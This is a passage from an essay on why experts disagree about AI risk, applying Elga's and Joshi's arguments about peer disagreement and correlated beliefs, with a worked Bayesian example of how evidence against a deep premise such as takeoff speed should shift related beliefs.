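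The moderates' own theory could easily have the same fault. Barnett and colleagues think developers will make AI safe the same way they have made it more obedient since the first GPT models, by releasing it, noticing problems and patching them. Any patched problem then counts as a success, and any unpatched one as work in progress. But they also make a riskier claim, that the most plausible future dangers have direct precedents in existing systems. A serious failure that nobody could find in weaker models, even after knowing what to look for, would count against that claim. Shlegeris said that nearly the same observation would change his mind. Pessimists could make a matching commitment by saying how many more generations of capable AI agents without such a surprise would make them less worried.

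### Allied disputes and suspicious agreement

Even if neither side can point to a decisive test, each has some evidence that it is mistaken, because intelligent people who have thought about the question for years disagree with it. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues that we should give such people's views as much weight as we would have expected them to deserve before we worked through the disputed question. If two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and name different winners, neither should be confident.

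Elga also explained why moral and political disputes rarely work out like this. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, how to treat dying infants and the place of rights in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these related questions, so she never had much reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. Both can reasonably stay confident. A pessimist may treat a moderate in the same way. If the pessimist thinks the moderate is wrong about takeoff, generalization and whether AIs will scheme, the moderate's low estimate of the risk gives the pessimist little reason to lower their own. This would explain why long conversations between the camps change so few minds, even if everyone is honest.

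But the excuse is weaker when two people disagree about less. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, they agree that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and Christiano thought they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. So neither can easily dismiss the other as somebody who gets everything wrong, and on Elga's view each should move some way towards the other. Yudkowsky and LeCun agree on far less, so they have less reason to move towards each other.

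In a 2020 paper, *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that correlated political beliefs should make partisans less confident. In American politics, a person's opinion on gun control is a good guide to their opinions on abortion and taxes, although these questions have little to do with one another. Someone who takes the party line on all of them must think that their own side is reliably right and the other side reliably wrong. The second belief is much stranger, because people who are merely ignorant should be right about some unrelated questions by luck. Joshi argues that it is hard to find a believable psychological explanation for why half the country would do worse than that.

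If five questions about AI were unrelated, and each were equally likely to have a pessimistic or an optimistic answer, all five answers would fall on the same side only one time in sixteen. Anyone who is pessimistic on all five, or optimistic on all five, has reason to wonder whether they reached those views separately.

The obvious reply is that Joshi's challenge applies only to beliefs that don't bear on one another, and many of the beliefs in this debate do. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has good reason to be pessimistic about several of the other questions too. The correlation between these beliefs is not in itself a reason to doubt them, just as detectives don't become less sure of a suspect's guilt because the motive, the fingerprints and the lack of an alibi all point the same way.

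This reply works better for some links than for others. Whether takeoff lasts a month clearly affects what a parliament can do in time, but not whether politicians are competent or whether people can recognize good alignment research. Someone who is also pessimistic about these matters needs other reasons for that pessimism. Pessimism doesn't have to spread in this way, since the superforecasters who estimated Carlsmith's premises showed almost no general tendency towards pessimism or optimism.

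People might also plausibly be wrong in the same direction on unrelated questions because their temperament or interests push them that way. Someone with an anxious disposition could overestimate every danger. The founders of an automation company have an incentive to underestimate every danger, and an organization that exists to warn people has an incentive to overestimate it. This answers Joshi's puzzle about how a whole camp could do worse than chance, but it doesn't favor either side, because each can say it about the other.

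### A few deep premises

The evidence so far shows too many stable mixed positions for there to be two closed worldviews, but the beliefs correlate too strongly to be fully separable. A compromise is that a few deep premises produce most of the correlation. Byrnes is the plainest example, since he traces nearly all of his pessimism to the kind of AI he expects. Cotra suggests a more general premise, which is how much someone expects AI to speed up science and technology. She has noticed that this expectation correlates closely with people's views on AI risk, and she says experts' expectations about AI's impact differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone who thinks AI will be like the internet and someone who thinks it will squeeze a century of research into a few years will naturally disagree about takeoff speed, institutions and the danger.

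The deep-premise account predicts that evidence against one belief will lower confidence in the others if it also counts against the premise they share. In an invented example, a person is 90 percent sure of a deep premise and holds several other beliefs, including that takeoff will be fast. Each is 90 percent likely if the premise is true and 20 percent likely if it is false, so the person starts out 83 percent confident in each. If the person then learns that takeoff will be slow, confidence falls to 53 percent in the premise and 57 percent in each of the other beliefs. If a second belief also proves false, confidence in the rest falls to 29 percent. If the beliefs were fully separable, confidence in the rest wouldn't have changed, and in a worldview that repaired itself, it would have stayed high. But if the person learns that takeoff will be slow only because chips are scarce, which has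 nothing to do with the deep premise, confidence in the other beliefs should stay at 83 percent.

Sudden shifts of this kind do happen. In an argument about whether Yudkowsky's views predict anything, one participant described having believed in shard theory, an account of how training gives AI systems their values. The participant abandoned the theory immediately after seeing a single experimental result, then returned to it after discovering that they had read the data backwards. People in the dispute over takeoff seldom report such clear changes of mind, perhaps because no single result bears so directly on their deep premises. A reader who recently went back through the 2021 debate judged that Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet but that the debate as a whole mildly favoured Christiano, because investment in AI and revenue from it had grown enormously before AGI, as Christiano had predicted.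 Another reader, watching the bet resolve, admitted to having lost track of what the underlying disagreement was.
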